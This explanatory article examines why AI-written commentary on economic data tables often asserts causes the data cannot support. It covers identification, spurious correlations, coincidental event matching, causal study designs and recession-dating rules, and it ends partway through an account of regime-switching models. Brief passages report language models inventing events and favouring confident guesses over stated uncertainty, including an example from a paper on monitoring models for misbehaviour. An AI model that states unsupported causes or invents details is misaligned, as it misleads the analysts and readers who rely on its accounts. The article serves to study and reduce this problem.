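# Unsupported causal claims in AI commentary on economic data

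## How a table of economic figures becomes a written explanation

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write a paragraph on how unemployment or prices moved from a small table of averages and trends. They often name a recession, a policy or a crisis as the cause, though the table seldom contains anything that could support this. Zhou, Yashwante and colleagues (2025) observe in *CaTS-Bench* that analysts, policymakers and journalists rarely inspect raw sequences of numbers and rely on written descriptions to judge trends.

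An invented example will serve throughout. A statistician has a time series, that is, a list of measurements of one thing in order of time. It consists of 32 quarterly unemployment rates for an unnamed country, without calendar dates. The statistician reduces it to a summary table:

| Quarters | Mean | Spread | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 5.0% | 0.2 | flat |
| 13–20 | 7.1% | 0.5 | rising |
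| 21–32 | 5.8% | 0.4 | falling |

Each row covers a segment, a stretch of the series that the statistician treats as one period. A new segment starts at each break, where the behaviour of the series changes. The spread is the standard deviation in percentage points, roughly how far a typical quarter is from the mean. A language model receives the table and writes, "Unemployment jumped because of the recession, then fell thanks to government stimulus."

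### Four kinds of statement

The commentary contains a description, a label, an association and a cause, and each needs different evidence.

A description restates the figures. The table supports the statement that unemployment went up and later came down, since the mean rises by 2.1 points at the first break and falls by 1.3 at the second. Even "jumped" has some support. If the eight figures for quarters 13–20 climb in a straight line with a standard deviation of 0.5, they would span about 1.5 points, from roughly 6.3% to 7.9%, with a sharp step up from 5% at the start. But the straight line is an assumption, since the table describes the trend only as "rising".

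"Recession" is a label that puts a period in a category. A writer who uses it needs a rule for what counts as a recession, and the usual rules use output and other figures that this table doesn't include.

An association is a statement that two things occur together, such as "unemployment was high during the recession and fell while the stimulus was in force." To check it, a reader would need the dates of the stimulus or a second column with spending figures. The table has neither, and it doesn't show that a stimulus took place.

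The words "because of" and "thanks to" add causal claims, which state that one thing brought about another. Verbs such as "drove" or "dampened" do the same. *Identifying economic narratives in large text corpora* (2025) defines an economic narrative as exactly two events and an asserted causal connection between them, so the invented commentary contains two narratives. It also notes that writers often imply causation through the order of events. "Unemployment fell after the government announced its stimulus" contains no causal word, but many readers will still take the stimulus as the reason.

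Only the description can be confirmed from the table. Suppose the statistician adds a column showing that stimulus spending began in quarter 20. The association can now be checked and is correct, but the cause remains uncertain. A confounder, a third factor that affects both the supposed cause and the supposed effect, could account for the pattern. For example, strong export demand might have raised the government revenue that paid for the stimulus while also leading firms to hire. Reverse causation, in which the supposed effect produces the supposed cause, is also possible, because governments pass stimulus packages when unemployment is high. The extra column is not enough for identification, the set of conditions under which data single out one causal explanation among those that fit.

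Research on charts offers another way to sort such sentences. Lundgard and Satyanarayan (2021), in *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions*, wanted to know what a written description should contain for readers who cannot see a chart. They asked 120 people to describe a selection of 50 charts, sorted the resulting corpus of 2,147 sentences, and arrived at four levels:

- Level 1 covers the construction of the chart, such as its type, title and axes.
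- Level 2 covers statistics that anyone can compute from the data, including means, extremes, correlations and comparisons.
- Level 3 covers overall patterns as a person perceives them, for instance prices that fluctuate but climb over the years.
- Level 4 brings in context from outside the chart: current events, politics, specialist knowledge and explanations.

Level 4 made up 12.9% of the sentences. One participant, describing a chart of technology share prices from 2000 to 2010, wrote that the big drop "was caused by financial crisis of 2007-2008". The chart showed only prices and dates. Another participant wrote that prices in the same chart fell "likely due to the financial crisis", which is a weaker claim but still Level 4.

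The levels only partly match the four kinds of statement. Descriptions fall under Levels 2 and 3, and an association between two plotted series is a Level 2 correlation. Labels and causes both fall under Level 4, along with background facts such as the date Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. Level 4 is therefore the first level that draws on outside knowledge, and a sentence at that level may have excellent evidence or none.

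Readers disagree on whether a description should interpret the data. When 30 blind and 90 sighted people ranked descriptions by usefulness, the sighted readers put Levels 3 and 4 highest and the blind readers Levels 2 and 3. Nineteen of the blind readers were emphatic that a description should leave out the author's interpretation and context, while 37 of the sighted readers favoured descriptions that told a story or drew a conclusion. So there is an audience for commentary that names causes. In 2021 Lundgard and Satyanarayan thought that only people and a few narrow systems could write Level 4 sentences, but language models now write them on request.

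### From series to prose

AI commentary on economic data is usually produced in five stages: raw series, segmentation, summary table, prompt and prose. Every stage loses information, and the later stages also add new material.

The 32 unemployment rates contain no information about wages, interest rates or legislation, and a quarterly figure doesn't show changes from month to month. The shape of a series does give some clue to what produced it. Merrill, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Still Struggle to Zero-shot Reason about Time Series*, call guessing that cause "etiological reasoning", and point out that a strong daily cycle fits sunlight better than a share price. They showed data scientists unlabelled plots of synthetic series and asked them to pick the right description out of four. The data scientists were right 66.1% of the time, compared with 25% for chance and 33.5%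 for GPT-4, a leading model of that period. However, the three wrong descriptions were drawn at random from other scenarios, and telling sunlight from share prices is far easier than choosing between two economic explanations of the same rise in unemployment.

The next step is segmentation, in which a person or a program decides where the series breaks. Methods disagree about where the breaks are. *LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection* (Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues, 2026) runs ten detection algorithms on a series, groups the detections that lie close together, and keeps a break when enough algorithms (five, for example) have detected it. The final date is a weighted average of the dates in the group. On seven series with one documented break each, this procedure found six of the breaks and reported four false ones. When the software instead chose a single algorithm to suit the data, it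 found three and reported one false one. The boundaries of a segment are thus estimates, but a label like "quarters 13–20" in a table makes them look exact. Segmentation can also make a slow change look sudden, because each segment must start at a specific date.

The summary table then reduces each segment to a mean, a spread and a word for the trend. In the invented example, 32 figures become three of each, which isn't enough to reconstruct the series. The table could look the same whether unemployment peaked in quarter 18 or quarter 20, or dipped temporarily halfway up. Lukassen and colleagues pass on the date, size and direction of the break, with the mean, standard deviation and trend for the 30 days on either side. Such a table does not show a pressure that built up over the preceding year. They also include a confidence score as a percentage, but acknowledge that these scores are heuristics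 and not calibrated probabilities.

The prompt is the text that the model receives, usually the data with instructions around them. Here the designers of a system largely decide whether the prose will contain causes, and published prompts differ widely:

- Zhou and colleagues cut a window out of a longer series, compute its mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum, and give the model these statistics with the full series and a plot. They instruct it not to add "any extra information beyond what is given". In a manual check of about 2,900 captions, over 98.6% were factually correct.
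- Ram, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *TSFM Meets LLM*, supply the name of an economic indicator with its dates and values, and ask for "2-3 plausible, interconnected macroeconomic drivers" at every data point, in a formal and objective tone.
- In *When Does Multimodality Lead to Better Time Series Forecasting?* (2025), the prompt casts the model as an analyst who explains a series "by imagining real-world events that could cause them".
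- Lukassen and colleagues ask for possible causes and for external events near the date of the break. They tell the model to flag speculation if it is unsure, and to avoid speculation "beyond what the data supports".

The requests for plausible drivers and imagined events come from forecasting research, where researchers needed large amounts of realistic text to go with their numbers and the text only had to be plausible. In a reporting tool, the same wording would produce invented explanations that read like an analyst's. Even the careful prompts contain conflicting instructions. The mean, spread and trend of one series are not evidence of any external event, so a model that strictly obeyed the last instruction of Lukassen and colleagues would have no event to offer. Zhou and colleagues forbid additions but, in the same prompt, ask for a comparison with global or regional norms, which their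 sample prompt on crime in a Los Angeles neighbourhood does not supply.

Before the model writes, some systems search a collection of documents and add passages that seem relevant to the prompt, to supplement what the model learned in training. Lukassen and colleagues take documents dated within, for example, 30 days of the break and rank them by a score that gives 70% of the weight to similarity of meaning and 30% to closeness in time. The top three passages go into the prompt. This gives the model real events to draw on, which is better than guessing, but it also favors events that happened around the time of the break, whether or not they caused it. The date limit would exclude a document from a year earlier about a tax change with a delayed effect.

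Writing the prose is the last step, and the model's training shapes what it writes. Developers first train the model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, on an enormous body of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the stages that follow. In instruction tuning, the model learns to carry out requests. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, on people's choices between pairs of answers, so that it can predict which answer they are likely to prefer. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes a newer variant in which fixed rules compare the output with a reference answer.

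According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who give these ratings often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, and reward models inherit the preference. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that training and the standard tests both reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Neither paper is about economic commentary, but the same incentives plausibly affect it, since "because of the recession" reads better than "the table gives no reason". Rewards based on reference answers are unlikely to help much here, because a rise in unemployment rarely has an agreed cause.

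The written explanation doesn't show where each part of a sentence came from. In the invented commentary, "fell" comes from the table, while "government stimulus" comes either from history the model recalled from its training or from no source at all. As a remedy, researchers propose grounding, which ties each statement to a named piece of evidence. Mundhra, Sato dos Santos and Benedikt (2026), in *Using LLMs for Explainable, Data-Driven Insight Generation from Time Series*, call an explanation grounded when verifiable evidence, from the series or from retrieved sources, explicitly supports every claim in it. They warn that without such constraints a model may invent causal mechanisms. They also describe a trade-off in how much input to give the model, since too much adds noise and too little leaves out context that the explanation needs.

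### Causal overreach, wrong numbers and invented events

Causal overreach means stating a causal claim more strongly than the evidence given to the writer supports, whether or not the claim is true.

If the commentary put average unemployment in quarters 13–20 at 8.1%, the figure would be wrong, and anyone could correct it from the table. If the country never had a stimulus, "government stimulus" would be an invented event, and a reader would need outside records to discover that. *LEMON* (2026), a paper on monitoring language models for misbehaviour, includes a typical invention: a model summarised an article about an airport worker's shift and added that the worker was "reportedly exhausted" and that the airline was investigating, neither of which was in the article. Even if the recession and the stimulus both took place and every figure is correct, the commentary still contains causal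 overreach, because the writer had only a table of unemployment rates. The opposite is causal caution, which means withholding the causal judgment and saying why: "Unemployment fell after quarter 20; the table has no information on policy, so it cannot show the reason."

The clause "whether or not the claim happens to be true" reflects one position in an older dispute about how to count errors. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, asked people to mark mistakes in computer-written basketball reports. Annotators could mark whatever was false in the world or whatever was missing from the input data. Thomson and Reiter chose the first standard because it was closer to what users want and easier for annotators who know the sport. By that standard, a program that has no schedule data but correctly names a team's next opponent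 makes no error. This works for basketball because an annotator can look up the schedule. Nobody can look up in the same way whether a stimulus lowered unemployment, so the practical test for a causal claim is to compare it with the evidence the writer had.

Existing error labels do not separate unsupported causal claims from other errors. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) sorts errors into incorrect facts, statements that a reader cannot check in the data, misleading statements and other errors. A wrong unemployment rate is an incorrect fact. An invented stimulus and an unsupported causal link between two real events are both uncheckable, so a count of uncheckable statements combines them.

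The labels in that paper come from a model judge, a language model that scores another model's output. The judge receives the data and the text, marks each faulty phrase and gives a reason. The judge in *LEMON* works similarly, and it flagged a correct explanation of DNA replication because the source passage did not contain it. Lukassen and colleagues instead give their judge the explanation and the name of the event that caused the break, and ask only whether the two match. Their test therefore accepts a lucky guess but fails an explanation that carefully declines to name a cause.

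## What a summary table can and cannot show about causes

In the invented table, average unemployment rises from 5.0% to 7.1% at quarter 13. Suppose that two things happened in that quarter: the government brought in a tax reform, and foreign demand for the country's exports collapsed. A simple model of the unemployment rate U in any quarter is

U = a + bP + cZ + e

Here a is the normal level of unemployment. The policy variable P is 0 before the tax reform and 1 afterwards, so b is the number of points the reform adds to unemployment. Z works the same way for the export slump, which adds c points. The last term, e, covers all other influences, which are assumed to average zero within each segment.

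### Two causes and one number

In quarters 1–12 both P and Z are 0, so the mean for those quarters gives a = 5.0. In quarters 13–20 both are 1, so the mean gives a + b + c = 7.1. Subtraction leaves b + c = 2.1. Any pair of effects that adds up to 2.1 fits the table equally well, for example:

| Effect of the tax reform (b) | Effect of the export slump (c) | What a correct commentary would state |
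|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0 | The reform caused the whole rise |
| 0 | 2.1 | The reform made no difference |
| −1 | 3.1 | The reform prevented a larger rise |

A writer who blames the reform using only the summary table has picked one of these pairs without evidence. If b is −1, the writer also has the direction of the effect wrong, because unemployment would have been a point higher without the reform. Economists would say the data do not identify b.

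More rows in which the reform and the slump both continue cannot separate b from c. Whether the statistician lists quarters 13–20 one by one or collects another ten years of such data, every new row has P = 1 and Z = 1 and again gives a + b + c. Adding any amount to b and subtracting it from c leaves that sum unchanged, so the extra rows measure b + c more precisely but leave b as uncertain as before. The last row of the invented table, where unemployment averages 5.8%, adds another unknown. Both factors are still present, so the model predicts 7.1%, and something else must account for the fall of 1.3 points and needs its own term in the equation.

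A row with only one of the two factors would help separate their effects. If exports had slumped in another period without a tax reform, and unemployment had averaged 6.6% in that period, c would be 1.6 and b would be 0.5. This calculation still assumes that an export slump has the same effect in both periods.

Flat rows are no easier to interpret. *Does Monetary Policy Matter?* (Romer and Romer, 2023) recalls an argument that Kareken and Solow made in 1963. If a central bank offset every other force acting on output, its policy would change constantly while output stayed still, and a naive analyst would conclude that the policy had no effect. In the equation above, that is the case where b = −3 and c = 3. The "flat" trend in quarters 1–12 could therefore be the result of two strong effects that cancel out.

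Software that explains economic forecasts has the same difficulty. A popular method, SHAP, gives each input to a forecasting model, such as inflation or the interest rate, a share of the credit for the forecast. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete, 2025) points out that when two inputs move together, one input's share includes part of the other's effect. The paper adds that SHAP describes the correlations a model uses, which may not be causal. A causal version of SHAP exists, but it requires a causal graph (a map of which variables affect which), which has to come from expert knowledge or a separate discovery algorithm.

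Causal discovery algorithms use the full series but still depend on assumptions. Cerutti (2025), in *Methodological Insights into Structural Causal Modelling and Uncertainty-Aware Forecasting for Economic Indicators*, applied one to quarterly figures for US GDP, economic growth, inflation and unemployment from 1970 to 2021. An earlier study of the same four indicators had found that inflation affects both GDP and unemployment, while in Cerutti's main analysis inflation was only loosely connected to the rest. The results do not strictly contradict each other, because the earlier graph shows effects within a quarter and Cerutti also looked for delayed ones. But a reader would get different answers from the two graphs about whether inflation raised unemployment. The strongest link between indicators that Cerutti reports, from growth to GDP, is partly arithmetic, since growth is the percentage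 change in GDP. The algorithm also assumes "faithfulness", meaning that causally connected variables always show a statistical connection. That assumption excludes cases like Kareken and Solow's central bank, where there is a causal effect but no statistical connection.

### Booms and slumps from chance

The derivation of b + c = 2.1 relied on e averaging zero within each segment. In many economic series it doesn't, because each value starts from the previous one and random influences accumulate. The extreme case is a random walk, in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step.

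For example, let unemployment start at 5.0% and toss a coin every quarter, adding 0.3 points for heads and subtracting 0.3 for tails. One possible outcome is:

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss | H | T | T | H | H | H | H | T | T | T | H | T |
| Rate (%) | 5.3 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.0 |

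The coin landed on heads in six of its twelve tosses. Yet the averages for quarters 1–4, 5–8 and 9–12 are 5.0%, 5.6% and 5.15%, which looks like a slump followed by a recovery. The rise comes from a run of four heads, and about 55% of all sequences of twelve tosses contain a run of at least four heads or four tails.

Chance is a weaker explanation for the 2.1-point rise in the invented table. If the quarterly steps of a random walk have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the gap between the averages of quarters 1–12 and 13–20 has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, and a gap of at least 2.1 points in either direction occurs less than 1% of the time. If the steps have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, it occurs about 10% of the time. The table doesn't give the size of the steps, but the small spread in quarters 1–12 suggests they were small, which counts against pure chance. However,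 these percentages apply only if the statistician chose the boundary between the two periods in advance. A program that searches all 32 quarters for the biggest shift will find large gaps more often.

Chance can also produce what looks like a business cycle. Slutzky (1937), in *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes*, took the last digits of numbers drawn in a Soviet government lottery and added them up ten at a time, moving along by one digit for each new sum. The digits were unrelated, but neighbouring sums share nine of their ten digits and so have a correlation of 0.9, which makes the sums rise and fall gradually, in waves. Slutzky compared this to a harvest, whose size depends on many days of rain.

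Slutzky plotted a short stretch of these random sums next to an index of English business cycles from 1855 to 1877 to show how similar the two can look. The stretch came from a much longer series, so the plot illustrates the similarity but doesn't test it. The lengths of the waves are better evidence. In a smoother series, which Slutzky made by summing the sums again, the length of a rise or fall varied by 48.6% around its average after he discarded the smallest ripples, compared with 47.0% for 93 business cycles in twelve countries.

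Slutzky noticed that a regular pattern in such a series lasts for several waves and then gives way, sometimes abruptly, to a different one. A segmentation program could report a break at that point even though the lottery had not changed. All the digits in the sums help cause the waves, so a commentary that attributed a slump to one digit would greatly exaggerate its role. If an economy worked this way, attributing a slump to one news event would be the same mistake.

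Two columns of figures that rise and fall together, such as unemployment and interest rates, may still be unrelated. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) tested pairs of random walks that a computer had generated independently, each 50 values long. At the 5% level, the standard test should find a relationship between unrelated series about 5 times in 100, but it found one 76 times in 100. When they tried to explain one random walk with five unrelated ones, the test found a relationship 96 times in 100. They estimated that for a single pair, an analyst would need a test value of 11.2, rather than the usual 2, to call the result significant. Giles (2015) explains that more data makes the problem worse, because the test values keep growing with the length of the series.

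Granger and Newbold argue that many economic series are close to random walks and recommend comparing period-to-period changes as well as levels. When they compared changes in their paired random walks, the share of false findings fell to 8%. They also cite a study that related British consumption between 1947 and 1962 to the money stock and one other variable. Those two variables accounted for 99% of the variation in the level of consumption but practically none of the variation in its changes. A summary table of averages reports levels, so a reader can't easily use it to compare the changes.

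Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, had already described the problem with real figures. Between 1866 and 1911, the proportion of marriages that took place in the Church of England had a correlation of 0.95 with the death rate. By the ordinary test, the odds against such a result by chance were many millions to one. Yule explained it using two slow waves that each take centuries to complete, with one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Their correlation over a full cycle is zero, but over a few decades each wave is almost a straight line, and two sloping straight lines have a correlation of +1 or −1. Extreme correlations are the most common kind in short samples from such series, and the invented table covers only eight years.

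Yule imagined an enthusiast who attributes both declines to the progress of science, and remarked that with a little ingenuity it is possible "to rationalize very nearly anything". The enthusiast's story is fluent, and science did progress, but it would have done so whether or not it affected weddings or deaths.

### Why a matching event is nearly always available

A commentator who sees a break in the unemployment data usually looks for an event at about the same time. How often would they find one even if events had no effect on unemployment?

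Suppose that candidate events, such as elections, budgets, strikes and foreign crises, arrive independently at an average rate of four a year. The commentator accepts any event within six months of the break on either side, since people sometimes act in anticipation. The search therefore covers a full year and contains four events on average. The chance of finding none is e^(−4), or about 2%, where e is here the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The chance of at least one match is therefore about 98%. The invented table has two breaks two years apart, and the chance of finding an event for both is about 96%.

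Other settings give other results:

| Candidate events per year | Accepted distance from the break | Chance of at least one match |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 months | 98% |
| 4 | 3 months | 86% |
| 4 | 30 days | 48% |
| 1 | 6 months | 63% |
| 52 | 30 days | over 99.9% |

A 30-day window, the example Lukassen and colleagues give for their retrieval system, is much stricter when the list of events is short. It provides hardly any protection against coincidental matches when the system searches a news archive with at least one plausible event every week. Real events tend to cluster, which leaves more windows empty than the formula predicts. But a commentator rarely has a fixed list and can always widen the search to smaller events or other countries.

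A match found in this way is almost worthless as evidence. The search is certain to succeed if a listed event near the break caused it, but it also succeeds 98% of the time if none did. Success therefore multiplies the odds that a listed event caused the break by only 1/0.98, or 1.02. A match is stronger evidence if the commentator names a single event before looking at the data. The invented series has 31 quarters in which a new segment could start, and new segments start in two of them. An unrelated event would fall in one of those two quarters about 6% of the time, so a match would multiply the odds by about 15, provided that a real effect would appear in the same quarter.

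Real effects often take longer. Romer and Romer estimate that unemployment begins to rise about five months after a deliberate tightening by the US central bank, and that the effect peaks after 27 months. A commentator who searched within six months of the peak would miss the decision that caused it and almost certainly find some other event.

### Designs that can support a causal claim

To separate b from c, researchers need data in which the policy and the other factor do not coincide, such as a comparison series. If a neighbouring country had the same export slump but no tax reform, and its average unemployment rose by 1.6 points at quarter 13, the slump would account for 1.6 of the 2.1 points and the reform for 0.5. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences.

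Estimating the reform's effect by comparing the two countries depends on the parallel-trends assumption. *Study Designs to Assess Real-World Interventions to Prevent COVID-19* describes this as the assumption that, without the policy, the treated group would have followed the same trend as the untreated one. Here, that means the slump alone would have raised unemployment by 1.6 points in both countries. If the first country depended more heavily on exports, the slump might explain its full 2.1-point rise, with no effect from the reform.

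Manca, Mackay and Lewsey (2026), in *Are We in Control?*, tested several ways of using a comparison series on simulated data. As in the example here, their simulation includes a confounder that starts at the same time as the policy and affects both series equally. They modelled it on a Scottish pilot in which police officers carried naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, with Glasgow as the treated area and Edinburgh as the comparison. Subtracting the comparison series from the treated one removes the shared confounder, and this approach had the lowest bias overall when they also allowed for a flexible curve over time. They warn, however, that violations of the trend assumption often can't be detected in the data.

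In an interrupted time series, the researcher fits a trend to many observations from before the policy, extends it past the start date, and compares this projection with what happened. The method needs the individual observations, so three averages are not enough. It also assumes that the old trend would have continued without the policy. *Evaluating the impact of incorporating clinical practice guidelines*, a study of antibiotic prescribing, says that the data cannot verify this assumption directly, and that researchers must use their knowledge of the setting to judge whether anything else changed.

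*How Do You Know Which Health Care Effectiveness Research You Can Trust?* describes a study of a programme in which influential doctors recommended better heart-attack drugs to their colleagues. Prescribing improved in the participating hospitals, but it also improved in control hospitals, which had no such programme. A before-and-after table for the participating hospitals alone would have made the programme appear responsible for a change that was happening anyway.

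Epidemiologists call this error history bias. *The use of controls in interrupted time series studies* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2018) recommends adding a control series to guard against it. A good control experiences the same outside events as the treated group and no others, and the policy does not affect it even indirectly. The imaginary neighbour would fail this last condition if firms moved there to avoid the new tax, because its unemployment would fall and the reform would look more harmful than it was.

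The choice of control is often a compromise. *Association between the 2012 Health and Social Care Act and specialist visits* examined a health reform that applied only to England. The other three UK nations were considered as controls, but Northern Ireland was left out because it had no equivalent data, and Scotland was preferred to Wales because its earlier figures were more stable. Even a good control doesn't establish the mechanism. Researchers compared head injuries in some Canadian provinces that made cycle helmets compulsory with those in provinces that had no such law. As Lopez Bernal and colleagues point out, this comparison can't show whether helmets protected cyclists or the law simply discouraged people from cycling. In an economic commentary, the phrase "as business confidence returned" is a claim about mechanism and needs separate evidence.

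In a natural experiment, circumstances unrelated to the outcome determine who receives a policy. Romer and Romer cite work by Chodorow-Reich and three co-authors, who used relatively random differences in how much stimulus money US states received under President Obama to estimate its effect on employment. The key assumption is that these differences were unrelated to how each state's economy would have developed anyway. Applying the result to the whole country requires a further assumption, since an extra dollar for one state may have a different effect from an extra dollar for all of them. This approach is of little use for studying monetary policy, which doesn't vary between states.

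To study the effects of monetary policy, Romer and Romer read the minutes and transcripts of the committee that sets US interest rates for the years 1946 to 2016, at 50 to 100 pages per meeting. They looked for times when policymakers thought the economy was running at a normal level but tightened policy because inflation was too high, knowing that jobs might suffer. In these cases, the policy change was not a response to the level of economic activity. They found nine, plus one case of deliberate loosening, and estimated that a tightening raises unemployment by up to 1.6 percentage points compared with no change in policy. The results for output and unemployment were similar when they left out any one of the ten episodes.

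This method assumes that the records give the real motives and that the researcher reads them impartially. In *Does Monetary Policy Matter?*, Romer and Romer (1989) found signs of hindsight in a classic history of US money by Friedman and Schwartz. Friedman and Schwartz treat the increases in banks' reserve requirements in 1936–37, which came before a sharp downturn, as a crucial experiment. An increase in 1941 was as large as each of the last two in 1936–37, yet they give it little importance. Romer and Romer suspect that Friedman and Schwartz would have judged it differently if a slump had followed. Their own rules are therefore to use only sources from the time, fix the criteria in advance, read the whole record with equal care, and document each decision. In *Narrative and VAR approaches to monetary policy*, Leeper (1997) objects that the narrative method has the same identification problems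 as the statistical models it was meant to improve on.

In 2023 Romer and Romer thought that computers could do some of this reading once researchers had decided what to look for, but they doubted that ten examples were enough to train one to make such a subtle judgment. That doubt applies less to language models, which can work from written criteria. Researchers still have to set the criteria first, because otherwise the model could pick a motive to fit the outcome.

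### The case for outside knowledge

Someone could object that this is the wrong standard because economists don't read tables in isolation. A commentator may know that exports collapsed, that similar collapses raised unemployment elsewhere, and that nothing else of comparable size happened that year. Concluding that the collapse caused the rise in unemployment is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for everything the commentator knows. Historians and doctors routinely reason this way.

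Economists also use evidence from outside a summary table to support causal claims, with good results. In 1989 Romer and Romer suspected that narrative evidence had done more than statistical tests to convince economists that monetary policy affects output. A standard example was the US central bank's commitment in 1979 to a harsh policy against inflation, which preceded what was then the most severe recession since World War II. A rule against every causal statement the table can't prove would therefore exclude a good deal of sound economics, and commentary written under it would leave out what many readers most want to know.

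The equation shows why this objection is correct. Suppose studies of other countries put the effect of such an export slump between 1.2 and 2.0 points. Then b must lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so the reform cannot have caused the whole rise. The estimate of the slump's effect comes from outside the table, but the table provides the total of 2.1, which a reader can use to check the explanation.

But only some outside knowledge helps to distinguish one cause from another. The fact that parliament passed the reform in quarter 13 is true, relevant and easy to verify, but it doesn't rule out any of the effects in the three pairs listed above, because the reform took place in every pair. Evidence supports a cause over a rival only if it is more probable under that cause than under the rival. Romer and Romer describe how the economist James Hamilton met this condition. In 1983 he had found that sharp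 rises in the price of oil tended to come before US recessions. Conditions in the US economy could have produced both, so Hamilton then used historical sources to argue that many of the price rises had originated outside the US economy.

General theory is a weaker kind of outside evidence, because a theory that allows any delay between cause and effect will fit almost any break in the data. Granger and Newbold complained that most theories are vague about how long an effect takes, while some econometricians accept a theory without testing it because it seems obviously right.

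An inference to the best explanation also depends on which explanations the commentator considered. A commentator who never considered exports will blame the tax reform for lack of an alternative. The text therefore has to present the outside evidence together with the rival explanation it bears on, so that readers can see which alternatives the writer considered. "Unemployment rose because of the tax reform" gives readers nothing to examine. A more useful version would be "Unemployment rose by 2.1 points. In a neighbouring country with the same export slump and no tax reform, it rose by 1.6 points, so exports probably account for most of the increase." A sceptic can then ask whether the neighbour's exports fell as far, or whether firms moved there to escape the tax.

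## When a stretch of data counts as a recession or a boom

The invented commentary attributes the rise in unemployment to "the recession". A reader needs to know whether there was a recession before asking whether it caused the rise. Economists use several rules to identify recessions, and these can give different results for the same quarters.

### Rules for dating a recession

In the United States, the usual authority is a committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The criteria are depth, diffusion and duration, and an extreme result on one can partly make up for a weak result on another. The committee counted the downturn of early 2020 as a recession, even though it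 lasted only two months, because it was so deep and widespread.

The committee studies monthly figures for income, employment, consumer spending, sales and industrial production. According to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating*, the committee has recently given most weight to payroll employment and to personal income without government transfers, but it follows no fixed formula. It waits for enough data to avoid changing its dates later. Since 1980 it has taken between 4 and 12 months to announce a peak, the month after which a recession begins, and up to 21 months to announce a trough. Commentary on last quarter's figures therefore usually can't rely on the committee's decision, because the committee hasn't made it yet.

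Newspapers often use a simpler rule: a recession is two consecutive quarters of falling gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. In *How Economists Define and Determine Recessions*, Wall calls this the Shiskin rule and explains that economists treat it as a warning sign rather than a definition. The rule is quick to check but ignores depth, so two consecutive falls of 0.1% count as a recession, while a single fall of 2% between two quarters of growth does not.

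Turning-point algorithms use the level of a series instead. In 1971 Gerhard Bry and Charlotte Boschan published a program that searches monthly data for months higher or lower than all five months on either side. It makes peaks and troughs alternate, and it discards any rise or fall shorter than five months and any full cycle shorter than 15. Economists later adapted it to quarterly data, with a window of two quarters on either side. Suppose output falls by 0.5%, rises by 0.1% and falls by 0.6% in successive quarters, with steady growth before and after. The two-quarter rule finds no recession, but the quarterly algorithm finds a contraction of about 1% over three quarters.

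Other rules use unemployment. The best known, from the economist Claudia Sahm, takes the average unemployment rate over the latest three months and subtracts the lowest such average from the past twelve months (Michaillat, 2026, *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests*). It signals a recession when the difference reaches half a percentage point.

The invented table meets this condition. Unemployment stayed close to 5.0% until quarter 12 and must have reached at least 7.1% at some point in the next eight quarters, so it rose by more than half a point within twelve months at least once. A writer could therefore defend the word "recession" by naming Sahm's rule, although economists developed it for the United States and the table describes an unnamed country.

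There is no agreed rule for what counts as a boom. The NBER committee calls every period outside a recession an expansion and considers expansion the normal state of the economy. An expansion can feel nothing like a boom. After the trough of June 2009, US payroll employment did not pass its previous peak until May 2014. In the invented table, unemployment falls during quarters 21–32 but averages 5.8%, higher than in quarters 1–12. If a language model calls those quarters a boom, readers have no agreed test to check the label against.

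### Regime-switching models and their unnamed states

A regime-switching model looks for recessions without any rule about falling quarters. It assumes that the economy moves between a small number of hidden states, and that growth behaves differently in each one. Qin and Qu (2026), in *Regime-Switching Models for Disaggregated Data*, start with a simple version for quarterly GDP growth Y:

State 1: Y = μ + δ + e

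State 2: Y = μ + e

Here μ is average growth in state 2, and δ is the difference between the two averages, which is zero or negative. The random term e has its own spread in each state. The probability of moving to another state depends only on the current state.

For example, let growth average 0.8% in state 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and −0.4% in state 1, with a standard deviation of 0.8. An economy in state 2 has a 5% chance of moving to state 1 in the next quarter, and an economy in state 1 has a 75% chance of staying there. The model then works through the series one quarter at a time:

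1. It starts with the probability from the previous quarter, say 5% for state 1.
2. It allows for a switch between states. The probability of state 1 becomes 0.05 × 0.75 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.085, or 8.5%.
3. It compares the new growth figure with each state. If growth is −0.1%, the bell curve for state 1 has a height of 0.465 at that point and the curve for state 2 a height of 0.158, so the figure is about three times as likely in state 1.
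4. It combines the two results. The probability of state 1 is 0.085 × 0.465 divided by (0.085 × 0.465 + 0.915 × 0.158), or about 21%.

If growth is −0.1% again in the next quarter, the same steps raise the probability to 42%. In practice, the software also has to estimate the averages, spreads and switching probabilities from the data. It usually also goes back over the whole series, so that later quarters help classify earlier ones.

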